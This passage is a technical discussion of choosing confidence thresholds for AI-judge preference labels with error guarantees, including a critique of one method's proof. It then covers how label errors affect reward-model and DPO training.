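When the cascade missed the target, it missed narrowly. In the worst of the 1,000 splits on TL;DR, agreement was 88.6% against a target of 90%. An earlier version of the paper lists how the acceptance rate depends on the target (Jung and colleagues averaged these figures over the same number of splits):

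| Target agreement | Average agreement | Lowest agreement in any split | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 70.5% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| 85% | 86.1% | 84.2% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 88.6% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 28.9% |

Lowering the permitted error from 10% to 5% roughly halves the number of labels a developer can train on, from 55,700 to 28,900 in a pool of 100,000.

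The cascade can also save money, depending on how the developer computes confidence. With five simulated annotators per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much in OpenAI charges as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much, and the acceptance rate on ChatArena fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. For a target of 80% agreement with the human labels, a cascade without GPT-4 cost an eighth as much as GPT-4 alone and accepted 68.3% of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 77.8% of pairs when it labeled every pair, so the weaker judges met a target that GPT-4 missed, but only by declining almost a third of the pairs.

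Fixed thresholds can also be too strict. Huang and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.9 to an image classifier, with a permitted error of 10%. Only 3.9% of the accepted labels were wrong, but the threshold let through only 67% of the classifier's correct labels. A calibrated threshold let through 80% and still met the 10% limit.

### The budget rule in SCOPE

Badshah and colleagues chose a smaller margin. At each threshold, every accepted calibration label that is right adds $\alpha$ to a budget, and every one that is wrong takes away $1-\alpha$. A threshold passes if the budget ends at 1 or more. In their notation the signs are reversed, with $S_i=1$ if the threshold accepts pair $i$ and $E_i=1$ if its label is wrong:

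$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}S_i\,(E_i-\alpha)\le -1$$

In the example with 210 accepted labels, the 190 right ones add 19 and the 20 wrong ones subtract 18. The total is exactly 1, so the threshold passes, although it failed the 90% binomial bound.

Writing $k$ for the number of wrong labels and $n_\lambda$ for the number accepted, the rule simplifies to

$$k+1\le\alpha\, n_\lambda .$$

The margin is thus one extra error, in case the next label is wrong. The table compares how many wrong labels each rule permits at a 10% target, with $\delta=0.1$ for the binomial bound.

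| Accepted calibration labels | Measured error only | Budget rule | Binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | always fails |
| 22 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 210 | 21 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 87 |

The margins differ because the budget rule is designed to give a guarantee in expectation, while the binomial bound gives a high-probability guarantee. Both rules approach the target as the number of calibration labels grows, but the binomial bound approaches it more slowly.

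Badshah and colleagues used half of each 2,000-pair dataset for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. At a 10% target, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and dataset, but the acceptance rates varied much more.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
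| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in eleven of these twelve cases. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, the fixed threshold accepted 90.7% of the pairs, and 25.1% of the accepted labels were wrong. The budget rule cut the error to 9.7% by accepting only 24.6% of the pairs.

At a 5% target, the same judge accepted 1.8% of the test pairs, an average of 18 out of 1,000. The rule cannot pass with fewer than 20 accepted calibration labels, so the judge probably accepted nothing in some splits. Even the 70-billion-parameter judge accepted only 7.2%.

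Badshah and colleagues emphasise that their method accepted 2.4 times as many MT-Bench pairs with Qwen2.5-7B as a threshold chosen on measured error alone. The gain must come from the better confidence score, because the budget rule is stricter than measured error when both use the same scores. The budget rule used token probabilities averaged over both answer orders, while the baselines used them from only one order.

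### Conformal p-values

Conformal Labeling, a method by Huang and colleagues, selects labels from a whole batch at once. It compares the model's confidence in each new label with its confidence in the calibration labels it got wrong. A new label with higher confidence than nearly all of those mistakes is unlikely to be a mistake itself.

1. Let the model label the $n$ calibration pairs and keep the confidence scores of the $n_0$ labels that are wrong.
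2. For each of the $m$ new labels, count the wrong calibration labels with higher confidence. Call this number $w_j$.
3. Turn the count into a p-value, where $U_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1:

$$p_j=\frac{w_j+U_j}{n_0+1}$$

4. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest and find the largest position $j$ that satisfies

$$p_{(j)}\le\frac{\alpha\, j}{m}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n_0+1} .$$

5. Accept the labels with the $j$ lowest p-values. If no position qualifies, accept nothing.

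(The formula in step 3 assumes that no two scores are equal. The full version multiplies $U_j$ by one plus the number of ties.)

In the ten-pair example from the first section, the wrong labels had scores of 0.91, 0.72, 0.58 and 0.53. A new label scoring 0.95 ranks above all four, so its p-value lies between 0 and 0.2. A new label scoring 0.80 ranks below one of them, so its p-value lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If a new label is wrong, its score is exchangeable with those of the calibration mistakes, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is rarely low.

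Without the factor $(n+1)/(n_0+1)$, step 4 is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a 1995 method for limiting false discoveries among many tests. It is too strict for labelling. If a share $\pi_0$ of all the model's labels is wrong, it holds the expected error among accepted labels to $\pi_0\alpha$, so with 20% of labels wrong and a 10% target, the expected error would be 2%. The extra factor corrects for this by estimating $1/\pi_0$ from the calibration set. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, it increased acceptance of Qwen3-32B's correct labels from 13% to 83%.

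The proof has two steps. Given the number of mistakes in the calibration set and the number $m_0$ in the new batch, the expected error among accepted labels is at most

$$\frac{m_0}{m}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n_0+1}\,\alpha .$$

Huang and colleagues then average over both numbers. For independent draws, the average of $m_0/m$ is $\pi_0$ and the average of $(n+1)/(n_0+1)$ is slightly less than $1/\pi_0$. They cancel, which leaves

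$$E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]\le\bigl[1-(1-\pi_0)^{n+1}\bigr]\,\alpha\le\alpha ,$$

with $V$ wrong labels among $R$ accepted ones, as in the previous section.

The condition in step 4 turns out to be close to the budget rule. Multiplying both sides by $n_0+1$ and rearranging gives

$$w_{(j)}+U_{(j)}\le\alpha\,(n+1)\,\frac{j}{m} .$$

The right-hand side is $\alpha$ times the number of calibration labels expected to pass, given the share $j/m$ that passes in the new batch. If 210 calibration labels and 42% of a large new batch pass, the limit is $0.1\times 501\times 0.42\approx 21.04$. Twenty errors plus a random number below 1 is below this limit, so Conformal Labeling would accept the same threshold as the budget rule.

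Huang and colleagues compared their method to selection with guaranteed risk, for which they set $\delta$ to 0.2. The table shows some of their results, averaged over 1,000 runs. The target was 10% in the first three rows and 5% in the last two, which use MATH-L5, a set of difficult maths problems.

| Task and model | Error with no selection | Conformal Labeling: error | Conformal Labeling: acceptance rate | Guaranteed risk: error | Guaranteed risk: acceptance rate |
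|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-34 | 26.7% | 9.8% | 64.6% | 7.5% | 58.0% |
| Medical exam questions, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 9.9% | 38.3% | 4.6% | 15.7% |
| MMLU exam questions, Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 10.0% | 72.4% | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| MATH-L5, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 8.9% | 5.0% | 75.4% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| MATH-L5, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.0% | 4.7% | 51.3% | 11.3% | 1.2% |

In the first four rows, the older method accepts fewer labels because its guarantee holds with high probability rather than in expectation. None of these tasks involves preferences, and all have answer keys, so the best evidence for AI judges still comes from Jung and Badshah and their colleagues. A weak confidence score reduced the number of labels accepted but not their accuracy. On ImageNet, one score let through 80% of the correct labels and another only 51%, with the same error.

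When the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, Conformal Labeling has nothing to compare the new labels with, so its p-values are random numbers. If $\alpha(n+1)$ is at least 1, the method accepts the whole batch. Otherwise, any labels it accepts are chosen at random, regardless of their confidence. In a coding test where the model's error was 0.6% and the target 1%, the method accepted everything with 100 flawless calibration answers, but under 2% of the correct answers with 50. A developer with a very accurate model should use more than $1/\alpha$ calibration pairs.

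### An 11% error among five labels

In the last row of the table, 11.3% of the labels chosen by selection with guaranteed risk were wrong, even though the target was 5% and the model's error was only 6.0% with no selection.

The method accepted only 1.16% of the answers to the 421 test problems, or about 4.9 per run, so one wrong answer adds about 20 percentage points to that run's error. Every run also drew on the same 721 problems, so if the model was confident and wrong on one or two of them, those answers would have ranked near the top in many runs.

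Huang and colleagues point out that the older method limits a ratio of expectations, whereas their table reports an expected ratio. That difference explains little in this row, because their figures for accepted answers and accepted correct answers imply that about 0.5 of the 4.9 accepted answers were wrong, so the ratio of expectations was also close to 11%.

A high average error doesn't by itself contradict the older guarantee, which allows failure for 20% of calibration sets. If the error were 5% in four-fifths of the runs and 37% in the rest, the average would be about 11%. But the experiment may also have accepted labels that the method had not certified. On the coding benchmark, with 100 calibration problems, the older method accepted between 0.98% and 1.00% of answers for all three models. A threshold set at the single most confident calibration answer would accept one new answer in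 101 on average, or 0.99%. The search probably used that threshold when no threshold passed, instead of accepting nothing.

A developer should therefore treat a threshold that accepts only a handful of calibration labels as a failure, even if the software returns it.

### Does the loosest passing threshold keep its guarantee?

Jung and colleagues stop at the first threshold that fails. Badshah and colleagues continue past failures and take the loosest threshold that passes, to accept as many labels as possible. They note that the budget can go up and down as the threshold loosens. According to their theorem, the ratio of expected errors to expected acceptances is still at most $\alpha$ for any exchangeable data.

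A simple case contradicts this. Suppose that confidence is useless, so that 20% of labels are wrong at every score, and that the target is 10%. Every threshold then has a true error of 20%, and the only way to meet the target is to accept nothing. But the ten most confident calibration labels are all right with probability $0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$, and that is enough to pass the budget rule. Counting the other ways to pass, the rule accepts some labels for about 16% of large calibration sets. One in five of those labels is wrong. The remaining calibration sets add neither errors nor acceptances, so

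$$\frac{E[V]}{E[R]}=0.2 ,$$

which is twice the stated limit.

Badshah and colleagues make an error in the proof when they assume that, at the chosen threshold, the new pair's expected effect on the budget equals the average over all $n+1$ pairs. This would be true if the rule for choosing the threshold treated all $n+1$ pairs alike, but it uses only the $n$ calibration pairs and picks a threshold where they did well. The new pair will therefore tend to do worse.

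Two works from 2026 deal with the general problem. Conformal risk control, the framework that Badshah and colleagues build on, limits an expected loss by tuning one setting, and its standard proof requires that the loss never rises as the setting becomes safer. Accepted-label error doesn't have this property. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain that picking the most aggressive setting that still looks safe favours settings whose risk the data happen to understate. They instead require every safer setting to pass as well:

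$$\hat\lambda_+=\inf\Bigl\{\lambda_0 : \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)\le\alpha\ \text{ for all } \lambda\ge\lambda_0\Bigr\}$$

Here $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on pair $i$, and larger values of $\lambda$ are safer. The full method adds an allowance for the unknown loss on the new pair. It goes from strict to loose, as Jung and colleagues do, but uses an average instead of an upper confidence bound. In a simulation with losses that rose and fell, the standard method exceeded its targets, while the new one stayed within them. Prinster and colleagues also used the new method to limit the share of false claims in answers to medical questions.

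Besides the order, Prinster and colleagues' proof requires the losses to be smooth and the procedure to be stable, where stable means that replacing one calibration example has little effect. In separate work from the same year, Anastasios Angelopoulos relies on a similar condition about leaving one example out. Prinster and colleagues consider their condition generally easier to satisfy, although their search is at least as cautious.

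Neither result can fully restore the theorem of Badshah and colleagues. When confidence is unrelated to whether a label is correct and 20% of labels are wrong, a flawless calibration set is unlikely but possible. Any rule that accepts some labels after a flawless calibration set will then accept labels of which 20% are wrong, and the ratio of expectations can't fall below 20% whatever the rule does with other calibration sets. A 10% limit on this ratio therefore can't hold for every distribution, whatever the search order, unless the rule accepts nothing even after a flawless calibration set.

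Stability can still make the violation small. Let $\varepsilon$ be the expected overrun per new pair, meaning the expected number of errors minus $\alpha$ times the expected number of acceptances. Dividing by the acceptance rate gives

$$\frac{E[V]}{E[R]}=\alpha+\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{acceptance rate}} .$$

If the overrun were 0.001, a rule with a 10% target that accepts 25% of the pairs would have an error of 10.4%. A rule with a 5% target that accepts 1.8% of the pairs would have an error of 10.6%, more than double its target.

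This fits the experiments by Badshah and colleagues, where errors averaged just below 10% when the judges accepted at least a quarter of the pairs. Their test was fairly hard because they split each dataset in half, so a calibration half with unusually few errors left a test half with unusually many. The budget rule is a reasonable approximation when it accepts hundreds of calibration labels, but a developer shouldn't rely on it when it accepts only twenty or thirty.

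The guarantees of the other two procedures still hold when confidence is useless. With the binomial bound, accepting anything in this case is a failure, which happens for at most a share $\delta$ of calibration sets. Conformal Labeling also takes the loosest position that passes, but it limits the expected ratio, which can stay within 10% here because empty batches count as error-free.

### Limiting the error of the whole dataset

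The problem with the search order disappears if people label every pair that the model declines, because the error of the whole dataset never falls as the threshold loosens. The PAC labels of Candès and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, take advantage of this. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Let the model label every pair in the dataset, with a confidence score for each label.
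2. Have experts label a random sample of the pairs.
3. For each threshold, use the sample to compute an upper confidence bound on the share of the whole dataset that would be wrong if the model labelled everything above the threshold and experts labelled the rest.
4. Choose the loosest threshold at which the bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, is within the limit.
5. Have experts label the pairs below the threshold.

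If $\tilde Y_i$ is the final label of pair $i$ and $Y_i$ the expert's label, the guarantee for a dataset of $N$ pairs is

$$P\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\tilde Y_i\ne Y_i\}\le\alpha\right)\ge 1-\delta .$$

This target is much easier to meet in the opening example. The 20 errors are now divided by all 500 calibration pairs, which gives a measured error of 4%. With $\delta=0.1$, the exact binomial bound is 5.4%, compared with 12.7% for the accepted labels alone. A developer who can tolerate 6% errors in the full dataset could use this threshold, but would need people to label the other 58% of the pool.

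Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, add a second model to reduce that cost. A fast language model labels the items with low uncertainty, a slower reasoning model labels those in the middle, and people label the rest. This takes two thresholds, $u_1$ and $u_2$, which the method sets together:

1. Run both models on $m$ calibration items, and request a human label for each item with probability $p$.
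2. For each pair of thresholds on a grid, estimate the error of the whole dataset. In the formula, $Z_i=1$ if item $i$ has a human label, and $\ell_i=1$ if the label that the item would receive is wrong:

$$\hat R(u_1,u_2)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{Z_i}{p}\,\ell_i(u_1,u_2)$$

3. Add a margin for chance, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the terms in the sum and $z_{1-\delta}$ is a quantile of the normal distribution (1.28 for $\delta=0.1$):

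$$\hat L(u_1,u_2)=\hat R(u_1,u_2)+z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

4. Among the threshold pairs with $\hat L$ at or below the limit, choose the one with the lowest estimated cost.

Dividing by $p$ makes up for the missing labels. If people label a quarter of the calibration items ($p = 1/4$), each mistake they find counts as four. A smaller $p$ saves money on calibration, but it makes the estimate noisier and so increases the margin.

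On 500 maths problems, the method cost 78.5% less than having humans label everything, and kept the error below 5%. The fast and slow models were two versions of Qwen3-4B. As with Conformal Labeling, the problems had known answers, so the saving may be smaller for preferences, where the models are less accurate.

Two assumptions matter when applying this method to preference pairs. The margin in step 3 relies on a normal approximation, which is only reliable for large samples. Zeng and colleagues note that a developer can replace it with a Hoeffding or Bernstein bound, which holds for any sample size but is usually wider. They also assume that the slow model is at least as accurate as the fast one, because the proof requires the error to move in only one direction as the thresholds loosen. Raising $u_1$ moves items from the slow model to the fast one, so if the slow model were worse on those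 items, the error would fall instead of rising. A developer can check this assumption on the calibration set by comparing the two models' accuracy within each range of confidence.

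## Training on the accepted labels

A guaranteed threshold limits how many accepted labels are wrong, but not how much harm the wrong labels do in training. That harm depends on which kinds of pairs are mislabeled and which pairs the threshold excluded.

The guarantee does give one direct result. Reward models and DPO both train by minimising $-\ln\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the margin in favour of the labelled winner. Reversing a label changes this loss by exactly the size of the margin:

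$$-\ln\sigma(-z)-\bigl(-\ln\sigma(z)\bigr)=z$$

If no margin exceeds 3 (95% confidence), 10% wrong labels change the average loss on the accepted pairs by at most 0.3. This limit is loose, since a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69. Two models with similar average losses can also behave very differently.

### Two datasets with 10% wrong labels

In an example with 1,000 accepted pairs, people prefer the longer answer in 500 and the shorter answer in the other 500. Each of the two datasets below has 100 wrong labels.

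| Dataset | Wrong labels where the longer answer is better | Wrong labels where the shorter answer is better | Labels favouring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Errors from a length bias | 0 | 100 | 600 |

A reward model whose only input was length would learn nothing from the first dataset, but after training on the second it would score longer answers $\ln(600/400)\approx 0.41$ points higher than shorter ones.

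Real reward models also read the content, so they can learn something more specific. Suppose the 100 biased errors all fall among 150 pairs in which the longer answer only adds padding. Two-thirds of the labels on those pairs then favour padding, and the model learns to prefer it. Random errors can't do this. By the same formula as for annotators' slips, if a share $p$ of people prefer an answer and labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the share of labels favouring that answer is

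$$q=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p .$$

If 10% of the labels are flipped, a 90% preference appears as 82%. The direction of the preference stays the same as long as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half. A 10% guarantee holds for both datasets.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which neural networks often tolerated a lot of random label error, but ordinary training didn't remove systematic error. Training a policy can then enlarge the bias. Research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data. Two methods of correcting the reward model weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

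Random errors still reduce performance somewhat. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench when a quarter of its training labels were replaced with random ones, 75.7% when half were replaced and 53.2% when all were. Some random labels are right by chance, so the error rates were lower than these shares. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a policy trained by DPO with 10% of its labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons with a policy trained on clean labels, where 50% would mean no harm. With 30% flipped, it won 34.5%.

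Random errors can also make a model rely more on length. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random before training two reward models. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average margin, and swapping about 33% halved the larger model's. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, a point at which the labels carried no information. The models seem to rely on length when the labels give them little else to learn.

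### A loss that corrects for random flips

If errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, the training loss can correct for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss with

$$\hat{\mathcal L}_\varepsilon=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mathcal L(w,l)$ is the ordinary loss for the label as given, $\mathcal L(l,w)$ is the loss for the reversed label, and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss is $1.125\,\mathcal L(w,l) - 0.125\,\mathcal L(l,w)$. Suppose the policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.8. The corrected loss is then 0.05 if the label is right and 1.78 if it is flipped. Since nine labels in ten are right, the average is 0.22, which is the ordinary loss for the correct label.

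The correction makes training noisier because it adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every training step. Each step therefore moves the policy further, including in the wrong direction when the label is flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate from their error bounds that training needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as it would with clean data, which is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

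In their main test, a small language model learned to write positive film reviews from preference data with 40% of the labels flipped. The corrected loss brought the average reward to 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88. A more cautious loss, which adds the two terms instead of subtracting one and so trains towards a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, reached only 0.83. On real dialogue data, where the true flip rate is unknown, they assumed 10%. Llama-2-7B then improved on its starting win rate by 51.2% with the corrected loss, compared with 45.8% with ordinary DPO.

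### Why an error bound is not a flip rate

A developer with a 10% guarantee might be tempted to set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. But 10% is an upper limit, and the actual error could be 2%. If a share $q$ of the labels favours an answer, the corrected loss trains the model towards a probability of

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

for that answer. Suppose 90% of people prefer it and 2% of labels are flipped, so that $q=0.884$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the model learns a probability of 98% instead of 90%. The developer can reduce this problem by using the error measured on the calibration set instead of the limit. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the rate by cross-validation.

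Error rates that differ between pairs are harder to correct for. If 2% of labels are flipped in one half of the data and 18% in the other, the average is 10%. A model trained with a correction based on that average learns a true 90% preference as 98% in the first half and 82% in the second. For the padding pairs, the correction increases the error. Only a third of their labels favour the better answer, and the corrected loss trains the model towards 29%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 33%.

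Pseudo-label errors are likely to vary in this way because a preference model with fixed weights gives a pair the same label every time and tends to make the same mistake on similar pairs.

One kind of systematic error reduces to random noise. A labeller may be wrong more often when the second answer is better than when the first is. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, training with these two error rates is equivalent to training with a single one, because the order of the answers is arbitrary. The result doesn't extend to errors that depend on features of the answers, such as their length.

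Other methods try to estimate which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains an extra network to predict each pair's flip probability, assuming that people's underlying preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reduces the weight of suspicious labels. At most half of the labels it flagged had been flipped, yet its policies won 54.1% of comparisons with clean-label DPO on average. They won 52.8% even when no labels had been flipped, so part of that gain doesn't come from handling flipped labels.

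### Fewer errors or more labels

A stricter target leaves fewer wrong labels but also fewer labels overall. We can roughly compare the two effects with the sample-size formula from Chowdhury and colleagues, in which $n$ labels with a random error rate of $\varepsilon$ are equivalent to about $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones. The table applies the formula to the acceptance rates and average errors that Jung and colleagues measured for their cascade of judges on summaries.

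| Target agreement | Acceptance rate | Average error | Clean labels that 100 pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% | 27.8% | 19 |
| 80% | 77.9% | 18.7% | 31 |
| 85% | 67.6% | 13.9% | 35 |
| 90% | 55.7% | 9.1% | 37 |
| 95% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 24 |

By this measure, a 90% target is the best of the five, and raising it to 95% loses about a third of the value. The value changes little between 85% and 90%. If the errors share a bias, a stricter target is worth more than the table indicates. The calculation also assumes that every pair is equally useful for training, which is unlikely.

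### The pairs that the threshold leaves out

A threshold selects pairs on which the model is confident. In the experiment by Jung and colleagues, people also agreed more on these pairs. Suppose half of a pool is easy pairs and half is close calls, and the threshold accepts 80% of the easy pairs and 20% of the close calls. The training set is then 80% easy pairs. A model trained on it may do well on easy pairs but learn little about close calls, where a developer has the most to gain from a better preference model.

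The guarantee doesn't cover this loss. If a threshold accepts 40% of the pool, and the trained model is wrong on 5% of pairs like the accepted ones and 40% of the rest, its error on the whole pool is 26%.

Confident labels also have little effect on a model that already agrees with them, because the size of a training step is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. A label with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with 0.6 gets a weight of 0.4. This is less of a problem if the developer restarts from the original weights, as He and colleagues did, or trains a different model, instead of continuing to train the model that produced the labels.

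### Do easy or hard pairs teach more?

In most experiments, DPO works better when trained on pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap between the two answers' ratings, which a language model had assigned. They trained a separate Llama-3-8B policy on 5,000 pairs from each part. The policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gaps narrowed. One possible reason is that DPO can lower the probability of both answers, including the preferred one, when the two are nearly alike.

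*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) varies the gap directly. The researchers sampled 200 answers per prompt, scored them and built pairs from different parts of the score range. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 34.6% with narrow gaps and 48.2% with the best choice of wide gaps. The usual method, which creates the widest gap by pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, did about three points worse than that best choice.

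Hard pairs can still be useful. Pang and colleagues applied DPO to the clear pairs, then trained the model to imitate the chosen answer in the 7,387 pairs with rating gaps below 0.5. This worked better than applying DPO to all the pairs. It is also a safer way to use doubtful labels, because imitating the worse of two almost equally good answers does little harm.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the experiments with rating gaps. It uses the gap between the rewards implied by a DPO-trained model's probabilities to select pairs that are difficult for that model. Reward models and policies trained on these pairs did better than those trained on pairs chosen by competing methods.

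The results are compatible if "difficulty" means something different in each. A small rating gap suggests that the answers are close in quality. A small gap in the trained model's own rewards may only mean that it hasn't learned to tell the answers apart, even if people find the choice obvious. Pairs of this second type are probably the most useful for training, but a model that labels its own data will tend to reject them because it is unsure about them. A separate, stronger judge can accept them, so a threshold on its confidence should lose less useful data than a threshold on the confidence of the model in training.

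In all these experiments, the labels for hard pairs came from the dataset or an outside scorer. If the model being trained had labelled these pairs itself, more of the labels would have been wrong, and the case for including the pairs would be weaker.

### Weighting pairs by the reliability of their answers

Instead of accepting or rejecting a label, a developer can use conformal methods to decide how much it counts. Conformal Feedback Alignment, the method of Chen and colleagues, asks how reliable the two answers are:

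1. Score each answer by how unusual it is for the model that wrote it. If the model's probabilities aren't available, sample several answers and check how often this one, or something like it, comes up.
2. Use a calibration set to build two conformal sets of answers, with coverage of 50% and 80% in the main experiments.
3. Give the pair the weight attached to the set that contains both answers, or the average of the two weights if the answers fall into different sets.
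4. Multiply the pair's loss by this weight, in DPO or in training a reward model.

Training on the accepted labels also assumes that a comparison between reliable answers has a reliable label. This often fails when the answers are close in quality, because two typical, sensible answers can be very hard to rank. The conformal guarantee concerns whether a set contains a correct answer, and it doesn't extend to the weights or the trained policy.

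Chen and colleagues tested three language models on three datasets with 100 calibration examples each, using both DPO and reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored the results out of 100. The weights raised the score in all 18 comparisons, by 0.31 to 1.62 points. The largest gain was nearly as big as the 1.77 points that plain DPO had added to the same model. In one further test, the method did better than weights based on confidence in the label. Weights obtained by asking a language model for its confidence did worse than plain DPO.

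### Shrinking updates when the reward is uncertain

Pan and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. One badly inflated reward can therefore distort the advantages of the whole group. In their example of the user who wanted a brief tip, the four answers have a mean reward of 9. The good answer, with a reward of 8, gets an advantage of −0.15, and the long, bad answer, with a reward of 20, gets +1.66.

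Their reward model also gives a conformal range for each reward. They convert the width of the range into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, subtract the average noise from the group's variance to estimate the real variance $\sigma_s^2$, and use the advantage

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_s}.$$

Suppose the bad answer's reward has a range 15 points wide at 90% coverage and the other three rewards are certain. The method then reduces the bad answer's advantage from 1.66 to 0.50. But the good answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.21, because the formula still compares its reward with the distorted mean of 9, so training still discourages it.

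Converting widths into variances requires the errors to be roughly normal, an assumption the conformal range doesn't need. The formula also uses the full width of the range where it should use half, which makes the noise variance four times too large for normal errors. And the calibration answers have to resemble those the policy writes during training.

The experiments test only how well the reward model predicts ratings, so they do not show whether the method improves policies, although the abstract mentions better alignment and less reward hacking. On the half of the answers with the narrowest ranges, the predictions explained 54.3% of the variance in HelpSteer's ratings, against 52.7% for the best competing method. In UltraFeedback, the figures were 79.4% and 77.0%. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

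### Training against the worst plausible preference

LatentCP-DPO, by Liu and colleagues, keeps every pair in training and uses each pair's conformal set to determine what the policy should learn from it. They first fit a policy by ordinary DPO on part of the human labels and calibrate prediction sets on the rest. The final policy then trains on unlabelled pairs, maximising its score on each pair under the least favourable preference probability in that pair's conformal set.

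If the set contains a single label, the quantity to maximise is

$$\ln\sigma(z)-\varepsilon\max(z,0),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\gamma}{\alpha},$$

where $z$ is the policy's margin in favour of that label, $\gamma$ is the permitted miss rate for labels and $\alpha$ is the one for the underlying reward differences. With $\gamma=0.04$ and $\alpha=0.30$, the best probability for the label is about 87%. When the policy already agrees with the label, this is the same as the cautious loss that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, with $\gamma/\alpha$ in place of the flip rate. If the set contains both labels or neither, the policy does best by giving each answer 50%.

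Training on a pair that an acceptance threshold would discard teaches the model that the two answers are equally good. This is right for a true tie but wrong when people clearly prefer one answer and the first policy couldn't detect that preference.

More unlabelled data doesn't cure such errors. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the policy falls short of the best possible one by at least a constant times

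$$\frac{d}{n}+(1-2\varepsilon)^2\left(\gamma+\frac{1}{n_{\text{cal}}}\right),$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $n$ is the number of unlabelled pairs and $n_{\text{cal}}$ is the number of calibration pairs. Only the first term shrinks as $n$ grows. The bias can be small in practice. In one simulation, the shortfall dropped from 0.00057 with 128 unlabelled pairs to 0.000027 with about a million, where it had almost reached its floor.

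Like the guarantee for reward differences, the theory requires a correct preference model. Mild violations of this requirement had a limited effect in a simulation with rankings of several answers. Swapping two neighbouring answers in 10% of the rankings increased the policy's shortfall by 7.5%.

The gains in accuracy are small. With Qwen3-8B and rankings of six answers, the policy ordered 66.6% of pairs correctly, against 66.5% for plain DPO. On 1,200 test pairs of human preferences from HelpSteer2, a much smaller model reached 59.7%, against 58.4% for plain DPO. The method helped more when training went on too long with noisy labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, plain DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% after four passes through the data to 54.1% after eight, while LatentCP-DPO stayed near 57.4%. Stopping plain DPO after four passes would have given most of the same benefit.

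### Does a guaranteed threshold train a better model?

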